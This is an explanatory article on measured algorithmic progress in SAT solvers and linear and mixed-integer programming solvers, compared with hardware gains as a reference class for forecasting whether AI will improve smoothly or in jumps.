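# Algorithmic progress in SAT solvers, chess engines and other software as a reference class for AI

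## How algorithmic progress is measured and why it is compared with AI

Software performance improves over time through both algorithmic and hardware progress. Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation, through better methods, tuning or implementation. Hardware progress means getting more computation per unit of time or money from better machines. In the units used by *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), hardware progress raises the number of arithmetic operations per dollar, and algorithmic progress raises the performance per operation. The two gains multiply, so a program that needs a tenth of the computation and runs on a machine ten times as fast finishes in a hundredth of the time.

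AI systems are largely software, so people who forecast AI use older programs as a reference class, a set of past cases that helps them estimate what a new case will be like. They mainly want to estimate whether AI will improve steadily or in jumps. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, explains that counting how often past technologies jumped gives a starting estimate for AI, which can then be revised as evidence about AI comes in. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group suggests that a single party could hardly gain a decisive advantage from AI without a large jump in progress. Its starting estimate for such a jump is low, and it finds none of the usual arguments for treating AI as an exception convincing, though it considers the question open.

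Katja Grace's survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at software in particular. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and was interested in the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, such an explosion might take that long too. She also thought that if improvements come in large jumps, a small group with one lucky insight could get ahead of everyone else and stay ahead.

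### Separating the program from the machine

The simplest way to isolate algorithmic progress is to time old and new programs on the same computer and the same fixed set of problems, called benchmark instances, so that any difference in speed has to come from the software. AI Index (2021), an annual survey of AI from Stanford University, did this for SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula of true-or-false variables can be made true. It timed 15 solvers from the 2016 to 2020 competitions on the same 400 instances and the same hardware.

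The reverse of this test runs the same program on different computers. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial optimisation program from around 2000 on 33 problems, once on a Pentium III of that era and once on a modern desktop chip. The modern chip was 21 times faster on average, but the factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47 depending on the problem, so even the speedup from hardware has no single value. In a companion test, keeping the rest of the modern chip busy halved its performance.

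A more ambitious design runs old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer with solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances. The new solvers on the old computer solved slightly more instances, so by this measure algorithms contributed slightly more than hardware over the two decades.

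These tests are hard to run. Fichte and colleagues compared the hunt for 20-year-old code to "digging through a burnt library". Web domains had lapsed, one solver's author had retired and its source code seemed to be lost, and another solver survived only as a file that no recent operating system would run. They also had to reject many modern instances because those were too large for the old computer. A crossed test can only use problems that both teams have some chance of solving, so its result doesn't reflect the problems that only a new program on a new machine can solve.

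Time limits also distort the measurement. If a program would need a year but the tester stops it after three hours, the record shows three hours, and the later program's speed-up looks smaller than it is. Koch and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction, which arises because testers usually discard problems that are too easy. The more they discard, the larger the measured speed-up. The choice of instances can bias the result in either direction, because collections fill up with problems that were difficult when submitted, but people also tend to formulate problems that the solvers of their day can handle.

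The effects of hardware and software also can't be separated completely. Programs from 2001 cannot use the extra memory and parallel processors of a modern machine, and programs that rely on those features will not run on a machine from 2001. Faster hardware may also lead to better algorithms. Robin Hanson, an economist who read Grace's survey in draft, observed in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that the two seemed to improve at rates within a factor of two, even though huge companies make chips through closely coordinated research while algorithms come mostly from many small groups who watch and copy one another. His preferred explanation was that ideas for better algorithms are plentiful but hard to explore on slow machines, so faster machines let researchers find the ones that work. He later added that some better algorithms may have been known all along but had too much overhead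 for small computers. If either explanation is right, some of the gain attributed to software in a same-machine test would not have happened without better hardware.

Often nobody can rerun the old programs. In those cases, Grace estimated how much of the total improvement came from faster computers and attributed the rest to algorithms. She used this method for chess and Go. It requires a lot of judgement, and any overestimate of the hardware share lowers the algorithmic share by the same amount.

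### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures jumps in progress, or discontinuities, in years so that they can be compared across technologies as different as chess programs and bridges. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the years that passed since the last record. The group reports discontinuities of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred years or more as large. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

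The gap between two chess programs' Elo ratings predicts their expected score against each other. If the best rating has risen 50 points a year and a new program gains 250 points at once, that gain represents 250 / 50 = 5 years of progress. If the previous record was a year old, one year of that progress was expected, so the discontinuity is four years, well under the threshold. A ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of 550 points, and a hundred-year one would require 5,050, which is more than the strongest programs' total rating.

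In an example from AI Impacts, a measure that has been rising by two units a year stands at 600 and reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. A large discontinuity is therefore easy to reach after a slow trend and nearly impossible after a fast one, which matters when comparing quickly improving software with physical technologies that improved slowly for centuries. Because the method subtracts elapsed years, it counts no discontinuity if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once.

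The answer also depends on the curve the researcher fits to the earlier points. Suppose a record doubled from 100 to 200 over ten years, then jumped to 400 a year later. On a straight line of ten units a year, the jump is worth 20 years of progress, or 19 after subtracting the year that passed. On an exponential curve that doubles every ten years, it is worth ten years, or nine after subtraction, and would not make the list. AI Impacts tends to choose the exponential curve in doubtful cases, and says that these are matters of judgement.

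### How the choice of scale changes the picture

Progress can also look explosive or rather modest depending on which quantity is on the vertical axis. Grace gives the example of a chess program whose speed repeatedly doubles. The number of board positions it examines doubles each time, and so grows exponentially with the number of doublings. The number of moves it can look ahead grows only with the logarithm of its speed, because every further level multiplies the positions to examine. One estimate that Grace cites is that each extra level requires a sixfold speed-up. The program's Elo rating rises by a roughly constant amount per doubling, about 60 points according to the folklore of chess programmers. Ten doublings thus make the program 1,024 times faster, let it see just under four levels deeper, and add perhaps 600 Elo points.

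Percentages can be especially misleading. Hernandez and Brown (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that raising accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is far more impressive than raising it from 89 to 94 percent, though both are gains of five points. The first gain cuts the error rate about 500-fold, while the second cuts it by less than half. Hernandez and Brown therefore hold performance fixed and measure how much less computation is needed to reach it, which is closer to how computer scientists have always judged sorting methods.

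Measured progress depends as much on the size of the problem as on the unit. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) calculated that methods for finding the nearest neighbour of a point in a data set had improved 15-fold in total for a hundred items and about four million-fold for a hundred million.

Grace doubted that any one scale suits every purpose. She thought the natural choice for judging whether a process of self-improvement would accelerate was to measure its output in the same terms as its input.

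### Grace's survey of six domains

Grace's six domains were SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large integers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The operations research was mostly mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear goal under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. She called the paper "a collection of first glances". She mainly gathered data on outputs, such as speeds and ratings, because hardly anyone records how many hours of work went into a program.

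Overall, she found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. This figure makes most sense in doublings. If better machines doubled performance ten times over some period, better algorithms added another five to ten doublings, a factor of 32 to about 1,000. The range summarizes noisy data, and some domains fall outside it. SAT solving times fell by about ten percent a year, so speed doubled every six or seven years, compared with about every two years for hardware under Moore's law (the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals). Some MILP programs doubled in speed every year.

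She also found that progress was fairly smooth on the scale of years. Yearly gains varied a good deal but were rarely zero, and chess, Go and factoring advanced by fairly consistent amounts over any few years. Progress was less even across individual problems and software versions. After two years, some SAT instances took almost as long to solve as before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. Some versions of MILP software brought more than five times as much improvement as others.

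Physics simulation had the thinnest evidence. Grace took it from the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004), which charts exponential growth in effective computing speed for magnetic fusion simulations, with software and hardware contributing about equally. The same report says that between 1970 and 1995, faster computers improved simulations of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnetic materials, by a factor of a thousand, while theoretical insight and better algorithms improved them by a further factor of ten million. Hanson quotes a comparable claim about the N-body problem, the motion of many bodies that attract one another, that over 30 years hardware brought a ten-millionfold improvement and software a ten-billionfold one.

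These numbers would put algorithmic progress well ahead of hardware progress, but they are weak evidence of typical rates. The Department of Energy report argued for "major, new, carefully balanced investments" in simulation, so its contributors had an incentive to pick examples that had gone well. Grace made the same point, and added that the fusion chart came with little explanation and left it unclear how much of the progress had come in sudden jumps.

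### Which cases get into the record

The same worry applies, less strongly, to the whole survey. People write about algorithms that have improved a lot, so a literature search finds fast-moving fields more easily than stagnant ones. In 2010 the U.S. President's council of science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors in many areas, but according to Sherry and Thompson, the supporting data came only from linear solvers. Convenience also affects which fields are included. In an online discussion of Grace's survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one participant thought the domains were chosen largely because their data were easiest to get, as a place to start.

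Grace describes another bias, which would persist even in a random sample of benchmarks. Qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vague ones, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, it is easier to track how well a voice recogniser works in one quiet setting than to track the range of settings in which it works at all, but that range may be what users care about.

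Grace dealt with this by trusting some kinds of evidence more than others. Competitions set their rules before anyone knows who will do well, whereas the writer of a retrospective can choose problems on which progress turned out to be very fast. In SAT solving, competitions recorded improvements of 5 to 15 percent a year, while retrospective surveys showed much faster progress. Grace advised treating many of her estimates as optimistic rather than representative. Optimistic estimates still indicate how fast algorithms improve when things go well.

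She also cautioned that past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future rates in AI once AI systems do research themselves and the economic value of better AI attracts far more investment.

### Measurements since 2013

The survey is now out of date. *Trends in algorithmic progress* (AI Impacts, 2017) restated its main result "with low confidence" and noted that nobody had updated the points since 2013. The machine learning findings were the most outdated. Grace had found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy over recent decades, with faster progress on some vision tasks, but by 2017 AI Impacts was reporting that the field had since made much more progress.

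Sherry and Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms instead of a handful of cases, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family is a set of methods for solving the same underlying problem. They counted a new method as an improvement if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the input. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because someone found a method whose steps no longer grew exponentially. Algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18 percent of families for inputs of a thousand items and in 43 percent for inputs of a billion. Because the rates vary so widely, an average over six domains depends heavily on which domains are chosen.

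That study covers only exact methods, whereas neural networks produce approximate answers. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examined approximation in 118 problems and found similarly uneven progress, with significant gains in about a fifth of them, some enormous. For running programs, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews measurements across computer science and finds that progress is often equivalent to doubling the available computation every one to two years, though some fields again stagnate. This pace is somewhat faster than Grace's range but of the same order.

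The later work seems to contradict her on smoothness. Sherry and Thompson found that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. A worst-case step count changes only when someone publishes a fundamentally better method, so it can only improve in jumps. A working solver or chess engine combines many techniques, most of which don't affect the worst case, and testers usually report its average performance over a large set of problems. Hernandez and Brown studied two decades in which MILP software doubled in speed every 13 months with surprising regularity, which they attributed partly to this averaging.

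## SAT solvers

SAT solvers made one large jump in performance around 2000 and have improved in smaller steps since. This progress is unusually well documented because researchers have tested solvers against one another on shared problems since 1992 and have kept many of the old programs.

SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability. A solver receives a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins several literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes at least one literal in every clause true. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four clauses: (x or y or z), (not x or not y or not z), (not x or y) and (y or z). Making x and y true and z false satisfies all four.

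A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, so a hundred variables allow about 10^30. In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete, which means that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be efficiently translated into SAT. A method that was fast on every formula would therefore solve all those problems quickly. As Vardi (2014) explains, determining whether such a method exists would settle whether P equals NP, one of the main open questions in mathematics and computer science. Every known method takes exponentially long on some formulas.

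The formulas that engineers care about are often much easier than the worst case. Companies use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software for errors, to plan sequences of actions and to work out which versions of software packages fit together. In bounded model checking, for example, an engineer asks whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within a fixed number of steps and translates the question into a formula. If the formula is satisfiable, the satisfying assignment describes the bug. Mathematicians have used solvers too, most famously on a problem about Pythagorean triples whose computer-generated proof can take up more than 200 terabytes. The usual explanation for these successes is that industrial formulas have hidden structure that solvers exploit, though nobody has a full theory of it. Solvers still do badly on certain random and cryptographic formulas.

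### Backtracking and clause learning

In the early 1990s the dominant method for both finding solutions and proving that none exists was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it around 1960. A DPLL solver picks a variable, tries a value for it and continues with the next variable. If some clause becomes false, the solver goes back to its latest choice and tries the other value.

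After every choice, the solver performs unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true, so the solver sets it without guessing. This may in turn force a literal in another clause, so one guess can fix thousands of variables.

Suppose a solver is given the clauses (not a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c), and guesses that a is true. The first two clauses then force b and c to be true, which makes both literals in the third clause false. This is a conflict, so a DPLL solver would go back and set a to false.

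João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced conflict-driven clause learning in their solver GRASP in 1996. It adds an analysis of why the conflict happened. The solver has recorded which clause forced each value, so it can trace the conflict backwards. The third clause failed because b and c were both true. The second clause forces c to be true whenever a is true, so a and b cannot both be true. The first clause forces b to be true whenever a is true, so a cannot be true. The solver adds "not a" to the formula as a new clause.

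In this small case the new clause saves no work, since backtracking would have set a to false anyway. But suppose the solver had already guessed values for twenty unrelated variables before it set a to true. A DPLL solver would then rule out that value only for that one combination of guesses. Whenever a later conflict made it change one of the twenty, it could set a to true again and run into the same conflict, up to about a million times (2^20). A clause-learning solver jumps back past all twenty guesses at once, sets a to false and never tries true again. In theory, clause learning can find exponentially shorter proofs than plain backtracking.

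But GRASP was slow at each step. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) points to its rule for choosing the next variable, which was designed to satisfy as many clauses as possible and took a lot of computation. Chaff, a solver from 2001, kept clause learning and made each step fast.

Chaff's first improvement was a data structure called watched literals. A clause cannot force a value while at least two of its literals are unassigned, so Chaff watches only two literals per clause. It checks the clause again only when one of those two becomes false. If it finds another literal that isn't false, it watches that one instead. Otherwise, the remaining watched literal must be true. In a clause of a hundred literals, Chaff can ignore changes to 98 of them. Backtracking also takes almost no work, because the watched literals don't need updating when the solver erases values.

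The second improvement was a branching rule, used to choose the next variable to guess, that was faster to compute. Chaff keeps a score for each variable, raises it when the variable appears in a newly learned clause, and reduces old scores over time. It then picks the unassigned variable with the highest score. This takes little computation and keeps the search focused on variables involved in recent conflicts.

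### The size of the jump

*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* reports that clause learning with this kind of branching rule was up to a hundred times faster than any other approach on formulas from bounded model checking, which had tens of thousands of variables and clauses. Marques-Silva's two tables of solving times, which Grace reproduces, show even larger gains on single instances. One table covers the years 1994 to 2001, and the other covers named solvers from 1994 to 2008.

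In the first table, the instance bf1355-638 took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. Three others were still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994. By 1996, two of them took less than a quarter of a second and the third took about 12 seconds. Another instance was not solved until 2001, when it took 2.9 seconds. The second table shows similar speedups from later solvers. Neither a backtracking solver from 1994 nor GRASP could solve the instance 4pipe_4_ooo within 1,800 seconds, but Chaff solved it in 17. After Chaff, the changes were much smaller and were sometimes slowdowns. On the same instance, MiniSat, from 2003, took 111 seconds, and PicoSAT, from 2008, took 45. The instance c6288 was unsolved in every column of both tables.

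These tables are good evidence that jumps happened, but not of how large jumps typically were. Marques-Silva chose the instances to illustrate fast progress, and had co-written one of the solvers responsible for it. It is also unclear which computers produced the times, though hardware changes between 1994 and 1996 could not explain a factor of 16,000. Each table includes only one solver or year before GRASP, so there is no earlier trend for calculating how many years of progress a jump represented.

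Donald Knuth's solvers allow a fairer test, because he wrote several generations of them in the same plain style, without tricks for particular hardware. Fichte and colleagues ran them on the 200 instances of their Time Leap Challenge, using both the old and the new computer. Knuth's clause-learning solver solved 30 instances on the old machine and 98 on the new one. His solver based on the older backtracking method solved six on each. Twenty years of better hardware didn't increase the number it solved, because an exponential search quickly uses up any constant speedup.

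### Gains between competitions

Grace studied the period after the jump, using the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. From 190,074 recorded solving times, she selected 189 cases in which an industrial or handcrafted instance appeared in two consecutive competitions and at least one program solved it. For each case, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best time two years earlier. She then averaged the ratios so that easy and hard instances counted equally.

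On average, the later solving time was 65 percent of the earlier one, a reduction of 19 percent a year, which would halve solving times about every three years and four months. The 19 percent rate is above the range of 5 to 15 percent a year that Grace gives in her summary of the competitions. Times fell by 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011. In 2011 the organisers switched to computers with a lower clock speed but more memory, and Grace thought the difference between the intervals was probably too large for the new machines to explain. The figure for the second interval is based on only 51 instances, though, 37 of which had originally taken more than 100 seconds.

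Harder instances improved more. Instances that had taken less than a second to solve became 9 percent faster per year, those that had taken between one and 100 seconds 14 percent, and those that had taken more than 100 seconds 24 percent. Some of this difference may be due to chance. Solving times are noisy, so an instance that happened to take unusually long in one competition will tend to be solved faster in the next, even if the solvers are no better. Individual results varied widely around these averages, and a few instances took two to ten times longer than before.

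Solver developers could also have tuned their programs to instances they had already seen. Grace checked for this using random instances, which the organisers newly generate for each competition. Solving times on those instances improved by 12 percent a year at the 25th percentile and by 29 percent at the 75th, so tuning to known problems probably didn't account for much of the progress.

The contrast with Marques-Silva's tables is partly real and partly a result of the method. Grace could calculate a speedup only for instances that solvers had finished in both competitions, so her average left out any that went from impossible to easy, as most of the impressive ones in the tables did. Still, a speedup of 16,000 times would take about 46 years at 19 percent a year, and nothing in the competition data suggests a general change of that size between 2007 and 2011.

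### The Time Leap Challenge

The Time Leap Challenge was meant to separate the effects of software and hardware over a long period, which neither of these sources does. The first version, from 2020, was seriously flawed because Fichte and colleagues did not check the solvers' answers. Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus". They found, for example, that the solver zChaff had declared an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable within a tenth of a second. They also objected to the small number of solvers and to the instance collection, which they considered uncommon.

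Fichte and colleagues published a corrected version in 2021. They removed zChaff, which had given nine wrong answers, and GRASP, which had a bug in the code that reads the formula. The old team now consisted of three solvers from 2003, while the new team still had one from 2016 and two from 2019. They kept the time limit and the instances, which came from competitions in 2009 and 2012. They also kept both computers, the Pentium III from 1999 and the 2019 machine, but now ran the 2019 machine's Intel Xeon processors at 2.6 GHz. Each solver could use 512 MB of memory. The table below gives the number of instances solved. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical program that picks the fastest member of its team for each instance.

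| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| siege_v3 (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| Virtual best of the old solvers | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| Virtual best of the new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 92 instances on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 91. Counting every instance that at least one solver in a group solved (the "virtual best solver"), the old solvers on the new computer led by 134 to 124. In the flawed first version of the comparison, the new solvers on the old computer had led by 94 to 80 on average, and the virtual best solvers had tied at 124. Biere and colleagues had expected that removing wrong answers would make the new solvers look much better. The opposite happened because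 Fichte and colleagues replaced the faulty solvers with stronger ones.

So the result is close to a draw, and *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, which shares three authors with the challenge, goes too far when it concludes that algorithmic progress dominates. The design does favour hardware in one respect, because the two computers are 20 years apart and the solvers only 13 to 16. Per year, the software gain was somewhat larger than the hardware gain. Both teams also used clause learning, so the comparison measures only the progress made after the biggest improvement in the field's history.

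Hardware and software progress also reinforced each other. Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 41 instances. Changing only the software added 51 and changing only the hardware added 49, but changing both added 145. Part of the reason is that developers write solvers for the machines they have. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition but solved far fewer instances on the Pentium than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues weren't sure why, but suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern processors with large caches (small, fast memories close to the processor).

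Two restrictions make the result less general. The memory limit was realistic for a computer from around 2002 but far below what current solvers normally use. The challenge also included only single-core solvers, so the result doesn't reflect most of the hardware improvements made since individual cores stopped getting much faster.

### The SAT Museum and the claim of stagnation

Marques-Silva and Sakallah, who created GRASP, have both argued in talks that SAT solving has had no major performance breakthrough for close to two decades. Biere and colleagues built the SAT Museum largely to answer this claim. They collected about 25 past competition winners and several other important solvers, going back to the winner of the first competition in 1992, and repaired the code so that it would run on a current system. They then ran all the solvers on the same type of computer from 2016, with a limit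 of 5,000 seconds per instance, on instances from six competitions between 2002 and 2022.

*The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) gives the complete counts. The table shows some of them for two of the six sets.

| Solver | Main addition | Solved of 300 (2011 set) | Solved of 400 (2022 set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | Backtracking with a better branching rule | 19 | 14 |
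| GRASP (1997 version) | Clause learning | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | Watched literals, cheap branching rule | 103 | 47 |
| BerkMin (2003) | Closer focus on recent conflicts | 125 | 77 |
| MiniSat (2005) | Shorter learned clauses, leaner code | 153 | 135 |
| SatELite with MiniSat (2005) | Simplifying the formula before the search | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | Simplification and search in one program | 193 | 190 |
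| Glucose (2012) | Better choice of which learned clauses to keep | 213 | 201 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | Separate phases for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | Local search, more aggressive simplification | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | Random walks | 249 | 281 |

In the first rows, GRASP solved fewer instances than the 1992 backtracking solver on all four sets from 2019 onwards, and more only on the sets from 2002 and 2011. Chaff solved three times as many as GRASP on the 2011 set and nearly seven times as many on the 2022 set. Clause learning alone could thus solve some problems of the 1990s almost instantly, but on large formulas it helped only once each step took little computation. The organisers of the SAT Competition (2026) likewise call refined implementation techniques vital to the field, alongside new algorithms.

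Biere and colleagues describe most yearly improvements after Chaff as rather slow, with jumps every three to five years. On the 2022 set, the winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 instances, the 2019 winner solved 245 and the 2020 winner solved 276. They trace one major jump to around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. Their counts suggest that much of this jump came from MiniSat's other improvements. On the 2022 set, BerkMin solved 77 instances and MiniSat alone solved 135, while adding the simplifier to MiniSat brought only 13 more. On the 2020 and 2021 sets, MiniSat with the simplifier did worse than MiniSat alone.

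Whether this evidence refutes the claim of stagnation depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Biere and colleagues rightly conclude that their results disprove the view that there was "no major progress", since the number of instances solved on the 2022 set nearly doubled from 2005 to 2022. But Marques-Silva and Sakallah were talking about a breakthrough, and the museum contains no later step as large as the one from GRASP to Chaff. Both sides can be right if many modest improvements added up to a large one. Many of these improvements built directly on earlier winners, helped by the open publication of MiniSat's code.

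The museum's results warrant a little caution. Its four authors have all taken part in the competitions as developers or organisers, as they point out, and benefit if the competitions appear to drive progress. Developers also test new ideas on the instances of past competitions, which could make recent solvers look better than they are. Biere and colleagues tried to counter this by including old sets, reasoning that anyone was unlikely to have tuned a 2022 solver for the instances of 2002. The ranking by age was much the same on those sets, although the newest solvers bunched together at 80 of 100 instances solved.

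Results outside the competitions are more mixed. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested solvers as components of larger programs that call them repeatedly. On a family of optimisation problems, the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 were generally no better than MiniSat. Bruno Dutertre tested solvers on formulas from software and hardware verification and found improvements over MiniSat, but the runner-up from the competition came only seventh. Some of the measured progress may therefore apply mainly to solving one difficult formula at a time, as solvers do in competitions.

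### Competitions since 2024

Recent winners have mostly been refinements of one program, Kissat. A new version won all three categories of the main track in 2024, and according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, the runners-up were descendants of earlier versions. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists three Kissat variants at the top of the main track's 26 solvers. They solved 327, 321 and 317 of the 400 instances. AI agents have since rewritten older solvers into versions that beat the 2025 winners.

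The winner of the 2026 main track combined Kissat with Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool. Many formulas contain interchangeable parts, such as identical machines in a scheduling problem, so one failed assignment has many equivalents. Satsuma adds clauses that exclude most of these before the search begins. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the combination solved 276 instances. The organisers compile a new set of instances every year, and SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed for 300 to 600 of them, so the lower total than in 2025 doesn't mean that solvers had become worse.

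Early solvers often crashed or gave wrong answers, and nobody could easily verify their claims that no solution existed. To get credit for declaring a formula unsatisfiable, a solver in today's main track must also produce a proof that a separate program can check. Under the 2025 rules, an instance counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Counts of solved instances do not reflect this gain in reliability.

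The 2026 results also show that adding processors can bring only a small improvement. The main-track winner was allowed 5,000 seconds on one core. Mallob, a parallel solver that also used Satsuma, solved 300 instances when allowed 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, and 301 in the cloud track, where it was allowed 200 seconds on 800 cores. Its cloud-track time limit was much shorter than the main-track winner's, but it was allowed 32 times as much processor time and solved only 25 more instances.

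## Linear and mixed-integer programming

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress comes from linear programming, where better algorithms made one planning problem about 43,000 times faster to solve in 15 years. Averages over many problems are much lower and depend heavily on how researchers treat problems that old programs could not solve.

A linear program asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression, such as a total cost, under linear constraints. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, gives a tiny version of a problem that the economist George Stigler published in 1945, which was to find the cheapest adequate diet. Let x and y be the portions of two foods that cost 1 each. The task is to minimise x + y, with neither amount negative, while meeting two requirements:

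- protein: 2x + y ≥ 3
- carbohydrates: x + 2y ≥ 3

On a graph, the permitted diets fill a region with three corners, at (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). In a problem like this, at least one corner is optimal. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. From (3, 0), which costs 3, it moves to (1, 1), which costs 2. The next corner, (0, 3), costs 3, so the method stops at (1, 1).

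Real problems have far too many corners to list. The simplex method takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed problems, but it usually needs far fewer in practice. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that the first solution of Stigler's full problem, with 77 variables, still took 120 person-days of hand calculation.

Modern solvers offer two alternatives. The dual simplex method starts from a solution that violates some constraints, and so has a better objective value than any feasible solution can achieve, then repairs the violations one by one. Barrier methods, also called interior-point methods, move through the interior of the feasible region instead of along its edges.

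### Whole numbers

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) requires some variables to be whole numbers, which makes problems much harder. Suppose the shop sells only whole portions and both requirements in the diet problem rise from 3 to 4. The best corner is now (4/3, 4/3), at a cost of 2⅔. Rounding down to (1, 1) provides too little of both nutrients, and rounding up to (2, 2) costs 4, which is more than necessary.

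MILP solvers handle this with branch-and-bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the resulting linear program, called the relaxation. Since x came out as 4/3, it then splits the problem into one branch with x ≤ 1 and another with x ≥ 2. Solving the first branch's relaxation gives (1, 2), a whole-number diet that costs 3. The best solution to the second branch's relaxation also costs 3, so nothing in that branch can be cheaper and the solver discards it. On a large problem, the solver may work through millions of these subproblems, called nodes.

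Most other techniques in a MILP solver are meant to reduce the number of nodes. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that excludes fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Adding the two diet requirements together gives 3x + 3y ≥ 8, so x + y must be at least 2⅔. Since x and y are whole numbers, x + y must be at least 3. With this constraint added, the cheapest corners are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the simplex method finds one of them without branching.

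Presolving simplifies a problem before the search begins by removing redundant variables and constraints and tightening limits. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, gives an extreme example in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). In simplified form, the problem is to maximise x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y can be any integers, including negative ones. Branching never finishes, because whenever one variable goes down the other can go up. Dividing the constraint by 2 and rounding down gives x + y ≤ 0, which immediately shows that the maximum is 0. A customer's model with only 51 variables had this flaw, and the solver had made no progress on it after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes.

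Solvers also use heuristics, which are quick ways to find good whole-number solutions. Finding a good solution early lets the solver discard more branches.

### The 82-year production plan

*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the U.S. President's council of science advisers, claimed that algorithms had improved faster than processors and cited an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. In his example, a production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and linear programming algorithms of the day. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is about 43 million times faster. The council attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms.

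The algorithmic factor appears to come from a test by Bixby. He ran several versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 to solve a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, so the software had become about 43,500 times faster.

Multiplying 29.8 days by the hardware factor of 1,000 gives about 82 years, so the famous figure is almost certainly a calculation. It is also rather hypothetical. Koch and colleagues report that the largest linear program Bixby's computer could handle in 1999 had about 1.7 million variables, and a typical computer from 1988 would probably not have had enough memory even to start on the planning model.

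The algorithmic factor was actually measured, but on only one model. Bixby also measured averages over many models. Grötschel (2004), in *OR on OR*, quotes Bixby's factors for 1988 to 2000 as 2,360 for algorithms and 800 for machines. By 2004, Bixby had raised them to 3,300 and 1,600. The planning model improved about 13 times as much as the average. Other models improved much less. *Real Time Applications* (2009) reports that the linear programs in a next-day planning tool took the 1988 version of CPLEX more than 40 hours, the 1994 version 18 minutes and the 2004 version 12 minutes. Almost all of that gain came by 1994, with the switch from the primal to the dual simplex method.

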